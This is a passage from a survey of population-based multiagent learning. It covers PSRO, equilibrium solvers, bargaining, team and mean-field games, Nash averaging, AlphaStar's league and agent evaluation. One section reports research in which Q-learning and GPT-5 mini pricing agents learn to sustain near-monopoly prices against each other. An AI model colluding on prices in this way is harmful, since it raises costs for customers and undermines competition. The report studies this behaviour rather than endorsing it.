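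| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything, so α-Rank on the full game gives it all the weight. Starting from C, PSRO with α-Rank adds D, then A, then B. α-Rank gives B at least a third of the weight among these four strategies, so C earns more than 30 on average because of its large win over B. The oracle returns C, which is already in the set, and the algorithm stops without finding X. Double oracle with a Nash solver would have to find X, because X is the only equilibrium.

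The remedy is a preference-based oracle, which counts how often a strategy wins and ignores by how much:

score of s = Σ πⱼ · [1 if s beats sⱼ, otherwise 0],

where πⱼ is the weight of strategy sⱼ. X scores 1, and each of the others scores less because it loses to at least one of the four.

With this oracle, the method provably reaches at least part of the sink component in symmetric two-player games. Muller and colleagues prove that it can fail in other games unless the oracle must return a strategy outside the set whenever one with a positive score exists. With that requirement, it finds at least one whole sink component. If the set already contains a member of a sink component, the method converges to that component, so in the stag hunt it also stays with Hare if it starts there.

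Learning programs normally maximise average payoff, not the number of wins. The two goals are equivalent in symmetric two-player games where every result is a win or a loss, but differ in many other games. In randomly generated games with four or five players and up to 30 strategies each, exact preference-based responses consistently found more of the α-Rank support than best responses did. The poker experiments were narrower because they paired α-Rank with ordinary best responses. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank reduced the sum of the players' regrets faster than the uniform solver or projected replicator dynamics. In two-player Kuhn poker, it did about as well as the Nash solver.

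### Bargaining

Negotiators gain from a deal but disagree about how to share it. John Nash's bargaining solution, a different idea from Nash equilibrium, picks the outcome that maximises

Π (uᵢ − dᵢ),

the product over the players of what each gains compared with dᵢ, its payoff if they reach no agreement. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a meta-strategy solver. The product is awkward to maximise, but its logarithm is concave in the joint distribution over profiles, so a simple gradient method works. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, assuming that every deal beats no deal by some minimum amount.

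The resulting mixture is not necessarily stable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it would favour cooperation, but a selfish player's best response to cooperation is to defect. To get stability, Li, Lanctot and colleagues also use the product to choose among correlated equilibria.

The solver was first tested on Colored Trails, a negotiation game in which two players make offers to a third. The test measured how far the outcomes were from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Solvers based on the bargaining solution took five of the top six places.

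Their second test was Deal or No Deal, in which two players with private valuations divide five to seven items. Everything on the table is worth 10 points in total to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. From more than 100 PSRO agents, the researchers chose four with different styles and added a program trained by self-play. Human participants earned real money for their points. In games between two people, each averaged 6.93. Games against the programs produced these averages:

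| Program | Human's points | Program's points | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Most cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Self-play learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |

The fairest program came closest to the human average, but the self-play learner earned more for itself. The fairest program used the maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium as its solver and the cooperative one used a uniform solver, so these results are not evidence for the bargaining solution as a solver. Both programs used bargaining theory in their oracle, which looked ahead with a tree search and scored outcomes by the product of the players' payoffs instead of the program's own payoff.

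### Responses that count other players' payoffs

Wang and Wellman studied this kind of change systematically. They keep the PSRO loop but alter the objective that each new strategy maximises. With u for the learner's payoff, v for the opponent's and a weight α between 0 and 1, their objectives are:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Standard | u |
| Nash product | αu + (1 − α)uv |
| Social welfare | αu + (1 − α)v |
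| Equity | αu − (1 − α)\|u − v\| |
| Harm to the opponent | αu − (1 − α)v |

The motivating example is the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 5. Both get one more than the lower number, and whoever named the higher number pays the other 2. If both name 5, each gets 6, but a player who names 4 against 5 gets 7. Standard double oracle starting from 5 adds 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, and ends with both players naming 1 and getting 2 each.

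Under the social welfare objective with α = 0.5, naming 5 against an opponent who names 5 scores 6, while naming 4 scores 5, so the process stays at 5. Each player could still gain 1 in payoff by undercutting, so the outcome is only an approximate equilibrium. With α = 0.8, undercutting scores slightly more, and the process falls to 1 again.

The main experiment was a bargaining game in which players alternate offers over several kinds of item, with private valuations and a discount for delay. Wang and Wellman combined five solvers with the standard, Nash product and social welfare objectives, and compared the final empirical games using the same solution concepts for each. With the Nash solver, the equilibria paid on average:

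| Objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Equity | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |
| Social welfare | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Nash product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

The social welfare objective raised the total payoff by 38% but left player 2 worse off than the standard objective did. The social welfare objective worked best at α = 0.8, which puts far more weight on the learner's own payoff than on the opponent's. Both the social welfare and Nash product objectives raised the total payoff with every solver tested.

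Choosing a different equilibrium in the empirical games built with the standard objective could not have produced the improvement, because no pure profile in those games had a total as high as 12.68. Deviations learned in the full game gained only about 0.01, which suggests that the profiles are near-equilibria, though a better learner might gain more.

They also tested the objectives in the computer-security game with 100 machines, using the pool of 125 strategies. The standard objective gave equilibria worth −56.67 to the defender and 27.50 to the attacker. The social-welfare objective raised both payoffs, to −13.43 and 53.43, because each side's actions lower its own payoff and can be wasted. Training to harm the opponent gave −84.91 and 84.98.

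In the stag hunt, every objective in the table that gives the learner's own payoff any weight still returns Hare. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other player does, so a learner who switches to Stag against one loses 3 and leaves the opponent's payoff unchanged. Counting the opponent's payoff helps when one player alone can raise it, but moving to Stag raises payoffs only if both players move together.

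Setting α = 0 in the social welfare objective leads to a different solution concept, Berge equilibrium, in which no player's payoff would rise if the others changed their strategies. Wang and Wellman prove that PSRO with this objective, a matching solver and exact responses stops at a Berge equilibrium in finite two-player games. In the traveller's dilemma, this equilibrium is 5 for both players. A Berge equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In a game where each player chooses −1 or 1 and earns −5 times its own choice plus the other's choice, both players choose 1 in the Berge equilibrium, for a total payoff of −8, while the Nash equilibrium gives a total of 8.

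Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, train the learner to maximise its own payoff but also steer it towards a strategy that imitates high-welfare behaviour. The method needs no extra simulation. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, it tended to find equilibria with higher total payoffs than ordinary PSRO did.

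### Teams

In games such as bridge, two teams have opposite interests and teammates share a payoff. *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) treats each team as one player whose pure strategies are joint plans, with one part for each member. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so it has a value and the double oracle guarantee applies. The solution concept is the team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (TMECor), in which teammates can draw a joint plan together before play starts but cannot communicate afterwards.

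Coordination can greatly improve players' chances. Suppose a defender guards one of two doors, and two attackers succeed only if they both choose the other. If they choose by tossing one shared coin, they succeed half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they succeed only a quarter of the time, because they choose different doors half the time.

In team games, the hard step of double oracle is computing a team's joint best response. This is intractable in general because the members have different private information and can signal only through their public actions. Exact methods run out of time or memory on games with more than a few tens of thousands of possible endings. Team-PSRO instead approximates the joint best response with cooperative reinforcement learning. A shared evaluator uses every member's private information during training, but the finished strategies do not need it.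 As the learned responses approach true best responses, the solution approaches a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device (TMECor).

A second version, Mix-and-Match, also combines one teammate's part of a joint plan with another teammate's part of a different plan. With ten joint plans, a team of two gets 100 combinations without further training, but the payoff table for two such teams grows from 100 entries to 10,000. Both versions beat self-play in a football simulation, and Mix-and-Match did better than basic Team-PSRO. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports further gains in the same simulation from having teammates coordinate in sequence.

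Sometimes one team also knows something the other does not. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a capture-the-flag game in which the Red team knows where its flag is, while the Blue team has only a probability for each location. The standard solution concept, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, maximises Blue's average payoff under those probabilities. If the flag is on the right with probability 0.6 and Blue wins only by searching the correct side, Blue should always go right. But if Red can choose where to put the flag, it can put it on the left, and Blue will always lose.

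Aggarwal and How argue for minimising worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between Blue's payoff and what Blue could have earned by knowing the location. In the two-location example, Blue would search each side half the time and win half the time wherever the flag was. Relying on the probabilities instead would win 60% of the time if they were right, but might never win if they were wrong. However, under the regret rule, a third location would take up a third of the searches, however unlikely it was.

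Their refinement limits how likely rare locations can become. Any group of locations whose total probability starts at or below δ must stay there, while the rest of the probability can move freely. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12 and δ = 0.12, the third location could become certain, but neither of the last two could exceed 0.12. Against a fixed Red strategy, Blue then earns on average at least what a fully informed Blue would, minus the worst average regret over the permitted distributions. Blue might still earn less than it would by maximising its worst-case payoff.

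The method only approximates the equilibrium because its double oracle loop solves a relaxed version of a difficult optimisation problem and uses deep reinforcement learning to compute responses. In capture-the-flag experiments, its strategies had substantially better worst-case results across flag locations than Bayesian Nash strategies.

### Very large populations

Mean-field games assume infinitely many identical players, so the number of players no longer matters. Each player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on how the whole population behaves, and no individual can affect the population. Finding a best response is therefore again a problem for a single learner in a fixed environment. In a mean-field Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating from the strategy everyone uses.

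The payoff table, however, no longer works when payoffs are not linear in the population's mixture. Suppose going to a beach is worth 1 − 4x² when a share x of the population goes, and staying at home is worth 0. A table would record 1 for going when nobody else does and −3 when everyone does. Averaging those entries with weights 1 − x and x makes going worth 1 − 4x, which gives an equilibrium at x = ¼. The true equilibrium is at x = ½.

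Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, search directly for the mixture of current strategies that leaves the least to gain from switching. They prove that the game restricted to these strategies has an equilibrium if rewards vary continuously with the population's behaviour. With exact responses and finitely many deterministic strategies, the loop of adding strategies then stops at a mean-field Nash equilibrium of the full game. The search can be hard because it may have many local optima. The paper also gives versions that use regret minimisation to reach correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

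Wang and Wellman (2021), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Mean Field Games*, also aim for Nash equilibrium. They solve each restricted game with fictitious play or replicator dynamics, querying the simulator for payoffs at the current mixture instead of reading them from a table. They too prove convergence to an equilibrium of the full game. In their tests, growing the strategy set this way did better than running fictitious play on the full game from the start.

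## Evaluating agents with a growing pool of strategies

The strategies in an empirical game can be finished programs, such as tournament entrants or the models a laboratory wants to compare. Researchers usually call such a strategy set a pool. They can rate the agents in the pool using an equilibrium of the empirical game, and test the ratings by training a new agent to beat those agents.

### Averages, cycles and copies

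The simplest rating is an agent's average win rate against the pool. Elo, the system that chess and Go players use, gives each agent a number rᵢ and predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Both ratings put the agents on a single line from weak to strong, which cannot describe a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example from Go. It involves two versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and a rival program called Zen:

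| Match | First program's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The three programs form a cycle in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other, and Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. An extended Elo, which gives each agent two extra numbers to describe its place in such cycles, predicts all three winners correctly.

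Averages also depend on which agents happen to be in the pool. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Counting a match against oneself as 50%, every agent averages 50%. Now enter extra copies of C:

| Copies of C | A's average | B's average | Each C's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 13% | 87% | 50% |

B looks like the best agent, although no agent has changed. This can happen even if nobody means to cheat, because a pool may contain many saved versions of the same program or many tests of the same skill.

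### Rating agents against the equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. They convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 99% becomes 4.6, 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −4.6. The table of log-odds defines a symmetric zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is the probability of each agent. This equilibrium spreads probability as evenly as possible, and a symmetric zero-sum game has only one.

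With one copy of C, the equilibrium gives each agent a probability of ⅓. With two copies, any split of C's ⅓ between them is still an equilibrium, and the highest-entropy one gives each copy ⅙. Every agent's rating is 0 in both cases. A plain average of the log-odds would give A −1.15 and B +1.15 with two copies. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes Nash averages, so an analyst can include every available agent without first removing duplicates.

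The method also works for agents and tasks. One player chooses an agent, and the other chooses the task on which that agent does worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 agents, one of them a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Programs had appeared to be better than humans on the collection, but under Nash averaging the human tied with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the collection has too many games that suit the programs and too few that test specifically human skills.

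Patrick Jordan and colleagues had used a closely related rating in 2007 to score trading agents. Their rating, which they called NE-regret, is how much less an agent earns against the equilibrium mixture than the mixture earns against itself. It works in games that are not zero-sum.

Small errors in the data can change equilibrium ratings sharply. Suppose X beats Y about 82% of the time and Y beats Z about 82% of the time. If Z beats X 51% of the time, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. If X beats Z 51% of the time instead, X beats both others and gets all the equilibrium weight, so Y's rating drops to about −1.5, which corresponds to its 18% win rate against X. An analyst needs about 10,000 games to tell a 51% win rate from an even match with reasonable confidence.

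An agent rated 0 can still be easy to beat. A, B and C all rate 0, but each loses to one of the others 99% of the time, and only the mixture is safe.

### Training an opponent to beat the agent

Nash averages are unaffected by copies of an agent, but they can be misleading when the pool is missing a strategy. Suppose the pool contains only A and B, and A wins 99% of their games. The equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating is −4.6. Someone then trains C, which beats A in almost every game but loses to B. Once C joins the pool, all three agents rate 0.

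The outer loop of empirical game-theoretic analysis tests an agent by freezing it and training a new one to beat it. If the new agent succeeds, its winnings are an estimate of how exploitable the frozen agent is. Adding the new agent to the pool and solving the game again gives new ratings.

The analyst can train an agent against a single agent or against the whole equilibrium mixture. Training against A might rediscover C, which is useful for judging A but adds nothing to a pool that already contains C. An agent that gains against the mixture, however, must be new to the pool.

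A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a learned response gives only a lower bound on regret, as Bighashdel and colleagues point out.

### Trading strategies

Researchers studying markets grew their strategy pools before deep learning made this common. Wellman and colleagues report that in 2005, Steve Phelps and colleagues compared two sets of rules for a double auction by modelling how trading strategies would spread under each. Although the study evaluated auction rules, its result still depended on which trading strategies were in the pool. The group later expanded that pool with the genetic search described earlier, which could add only variations of one bidding rule.

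A fixed pool of strategies was enough to study why the Trading Agent Competition's 2003 supply chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting, because the question concerned only that tournament's entrants.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known agent that came from a growing pool. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies, and see only part of the map. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the first version trained for 14 days in a league that kept adding frozen copies of its agents. For its matches against professionals, the team drew agents from the equilibrium mixture of the league, without using the same one twice. The agents beat both Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0.

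Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the larger league that followed later in 2019. It trained twelve agents for 44 days and created almost 900 frozen players. Three kinds of agent differed mainly in their opponents:

- The three main agents, one for each race, spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players. The rest were mostly against past players they could no longer beat.
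- The three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- The six league exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When agent A trained against past players, the program usually chose opponent B with probability proportional to (1 − P(A beats B))ᵖ. With p = 2, three opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. The exploiters used reinforcement learning as their oracle, and each joined the league when it won more than 70% of its games against its targets or reached a time limit. The program then always reset the main exploiters to their starting point and sometimes reset the league exploiters, which kept the search from settling on one kind of attack.

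Smaller experiments on one map and one race measured what the exploiters contributed. Main agents reached an Elo of 1540 alone, 1693 with main exploiters and 1824 with both kinds of exploiter. The researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1519, close to the 1540 of the method they adopted, so Elo barely reflected that self-play forgets how to beat old strategies. Self-play's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

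As the main league trained, its equilibrium mixture put most of its weight on recent players. One player, created on day 20, entered the mixture immediately and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. This is evidence that the agents did not cycle, but it does not rule out that a strategy no league player used could beat them.

The main exploiters, which were trained only to beat the main agents, did worse against them as training went on. The main agents also improved against a set of validation agents that were never in the league and followed particular human strategies. On the game's public servers, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

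These tests may all have missed strategies unlike anything humans play. Every league agent began as a network that imitated human games and lost reward whenever its play moved away from that network's, so such strategies could have been missing from the pool, the exploiters and the validation set. Vinyals and colleagues also note that the online games did not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly, because its opponents did not know who they were facing.

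### Rating learning algorithms

A learning algorithm can produce very different agents from different random seeds. In a negotiation game, for example, two runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, rate each algorithm as a mixture over the agents it produces.

One study compared 14 learning methods and three simple hand-written bargainers on the negotiation game Deal or No Deal, with ten seeds for each method. After simulating 20,000 games for every pair of agents, it built a 17-by-17 payoff table by drawing ten seeds per method, with repeats allowed, and averaging their results. It then found the table's highest-entropy Nash equilibrium and calculated each method's NE-regret against it. Repeating the seed draws and these calculations a million times gave a range of uncertainty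 for every rating.

Here are some of the results for a version with up to ten rounds and no penalty for delay:

| Method | NE-regret | Average points against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 6.158 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 | 6.215 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 6.074 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 5.904 |
| Independent learners with search | 0.480 | 6.088 |
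| Always accepts | 3.189 | 3.773 |

R-NaD is a self-play method that earlier produced a strong Stratego program. Agents with search look ahead before each move, and Gumbel search also does this during training. Independent learners with search came third by average points but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman argue that success against weak strategies distorts the average in this way.

In a second version, delay reduced the payoffs and each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the game. The same four methods had the lowest regret, in the same order. They also ranked highest by average, so the choice of rating mattered less in this version.

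The evaluation used a fixed pool of methods. PSRO grew its own strategy set during training, but nobody trained a new opponent against the highest-rated methods. Those methods also tended to be part of the equilibrium mixture that determined the ratings, so a low regret for R-NaD with search partly reflects how well its agents negotiate with each other. Adding a method that negotiates differently could change the mixture and the ranking.

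### Would rational sellers choose to collude?

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. A 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues found this with pairs of Q-learning programs that used identical settings and took about 1.5 million rounds to learn to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether sellers would choose such programs if they had several to pick from and limited time to adapt.

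They measure collusion with the index

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0% when the sellers compete fully and 100% when they act like a single monopolist. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how well each did with its training partner and how well it did against a best response. A strategy in their empirical game combines a starting policy from one of these groups with a learning rate for the actual contest. They solved 40 sampled games with ten such strategies each, over 10,000 rounds of pricing, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

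When the sellers had equal costs, it was an equilibrium for both to choose a fast-learning policy from the "colluding" group, and the index was about 70%. A mixed equilibrium had an index of about 50%. When their costs were unequal, collusion largely disappeared because the low-cost seller gained more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% with even more unequal costs, but they had not let the sellers choose different programs.

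The results depended on which strategies were in the pool. When Luo and colleagues added strategies with more pessimistic initial estimates of future profit, the equilibrium moved to cautious policies with less collusion. They also tested UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. A pool of UCB strategies colluded more than the Q-learning pool. When they added one Q-learning strategy with a random start, it became part of the equilibrium, although most strategies in the Q-learning pool had dominated it.

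Luo and colleagues calculated exact best responses with value iteration, but used them only to classify the starting policies, not to add new strategies. This matters for the 70% figure because they defined the "colluding" group as policies that a best response can exploit. Fast learning protected such a policy against the other nine strategies, but a program trained to exploit both the policy and its learning rule might do better against it.

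They also built a pool of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with four price levels and 50 rounds. They considered 24 combinations of model, instructions and record of past play, and chose six for the game. In each of the two pure equilibria, both sellers used the same agent and earned nearly the full monopoly profit. One of these agents had a prompt containing a record of play against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. The other had a record of play against a Q-learning policy that sustains collusion even against a best response. An agent with no record priced competitively unless the starting prices were high. The result depends heavily on the records that the researchers supplied, and the final pool did not include GPT-5 nano, a smaller model that mostly went straight to competitive prices.

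### Limiting what defenders can see

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) grow one side's pool and leave the other fixed. Attackers on a map try to reach flags, and defenders try to intercept them. The defenders follow a fixed, simple rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker they can see. Their only strategic choice is which parts of the map to hide from each defender before play starts. Hiding an attacker from a defender can help, for example by making the defender wait in the right place instead of chasing.

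Two defenders on a map with 200 locations have up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of views. The double oracle algorithm starts with full visibility and uses reinforcement learning to find a better combination against the current mixture of attackers. The attackers' oracle is exact because it has only three movement rules to check. The researchers tried ten random starting positions in each setting, with at most two captures possible per game. The average number of captures was:

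| Defenders' rule and map | Full visibility | Random views | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, 100 locations | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol, 100 locations | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol, 200 locations | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

The learned oracle is not guaranteed to find a best response, but in some runs it reached zero captures. No defence can do better, so the response in those runs was a best response if the simulated payoffs were accurate.

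That certainty applies only to the three attackers. In a detailed example on the larger map, each new attacker immediately received the most weight in the equilibrium, and captures rose from zero until the defence adapted. Frost and colleagues call this overfitting a critical limitation and have not tested the views against attackers outside the library. The repeated pattern suggests that a fourth attacker could succeed in the same way.

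### Rating language models

Collections of test prompts for language models overlap, which can skew average scores. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding prompts and 50 on writing prompts, while model B scores 60 and 80. With one prompt of each kind, both average 70. With ten copies of the coding prompt and one writing prompt, A averages 86 and B 62. The copies don't change the equilibrium of a game in which an opponent picks the prompts. The opponent chooses coding half of the time, and both models score 70.

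The opponent's freedom to pick prompts also creates a risk. If the pool gains one prompt with a faulty answer key, on which A scores 20 and B scores 25, the opponent will always choose that prompt, and B will become the top model because of the error. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging is only as good as its data and that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights it assigns.

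Copies can affect the ratings again if the game is not zero-sum, which can happen when more than two parties are involved. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers heading towards each other can each swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −12 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves with probability 11/12, and both actions are worth −1/12. There are also two equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other never does.

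The highest-entropy rule picks the mixed equilibrium, whose total entropy for the two players is 0.574. If the analyst adds a copy of "straight", its entropy rises to 0.689. But the driver who always goes straight can now divide that choice between two copies, which raises the entropy of each lopsided equilibrium from 0 to 0.693. The rule therefore switches to a lopsided equilibrium, in which the swerving driver's actions are worth −1 and −12. The paper proposes a different selection rule that still picks the mixed equilibrium after the copy is added. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also proposes a rating for general games that does not change when strategies are copied, and notes that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to many players did not guarantee this.

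Neither remedy adds a model or prompt that nobody has entered. For language models, the code-writing system of Hennes and colleagues comes closer, because each round adds a program written to beat the current mixture. However, its final test in rock-paper-scissors used a fixed pool of competition programs.

### Do real opponents play the equilibrium?

An equilibrium-based rating gives most weight to opponents that rational players would use, but deployed agents may face other opponents. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, argue that learning agents can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even in simple two-player games and may behave unpredictably. They prefer α-Rank, the rating based on long-run evolution, and use it to rank a fixed set of playing styles in a cooperative graph-colouring game.

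Averaging over the pool also makes an assumption about opponents, because it weights them all equally. Li and Wellman had already questioned this in 2024, arguing that obviously flawed opponents are less likely to turn up in practice. If there is evidence that real opponents are flawed in a particular way, Li and Wellman recommend measuring regret against a solution concept that captures the flaw. Their objection is therefore mainly to the choice of mixture, and the rest of the method stays the same.

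The best mixture depends on whether the opponents will adapt. Suppose 60% of a program's opponents play Rock, and 20% each play Paper and Scissors. Against them Paper earns 0.4 per game, Rock earns 0 and Scissors loses 0.4, while an equilibrium rating rates all three equally. If the opponents never change, Paper is the best choice and the equilibrium rating is unhelpful. If they notice and switch to Scissors, a program that always plays Paper loses every game. Best-response training measures that loss without any assumption about how common such opponents are.
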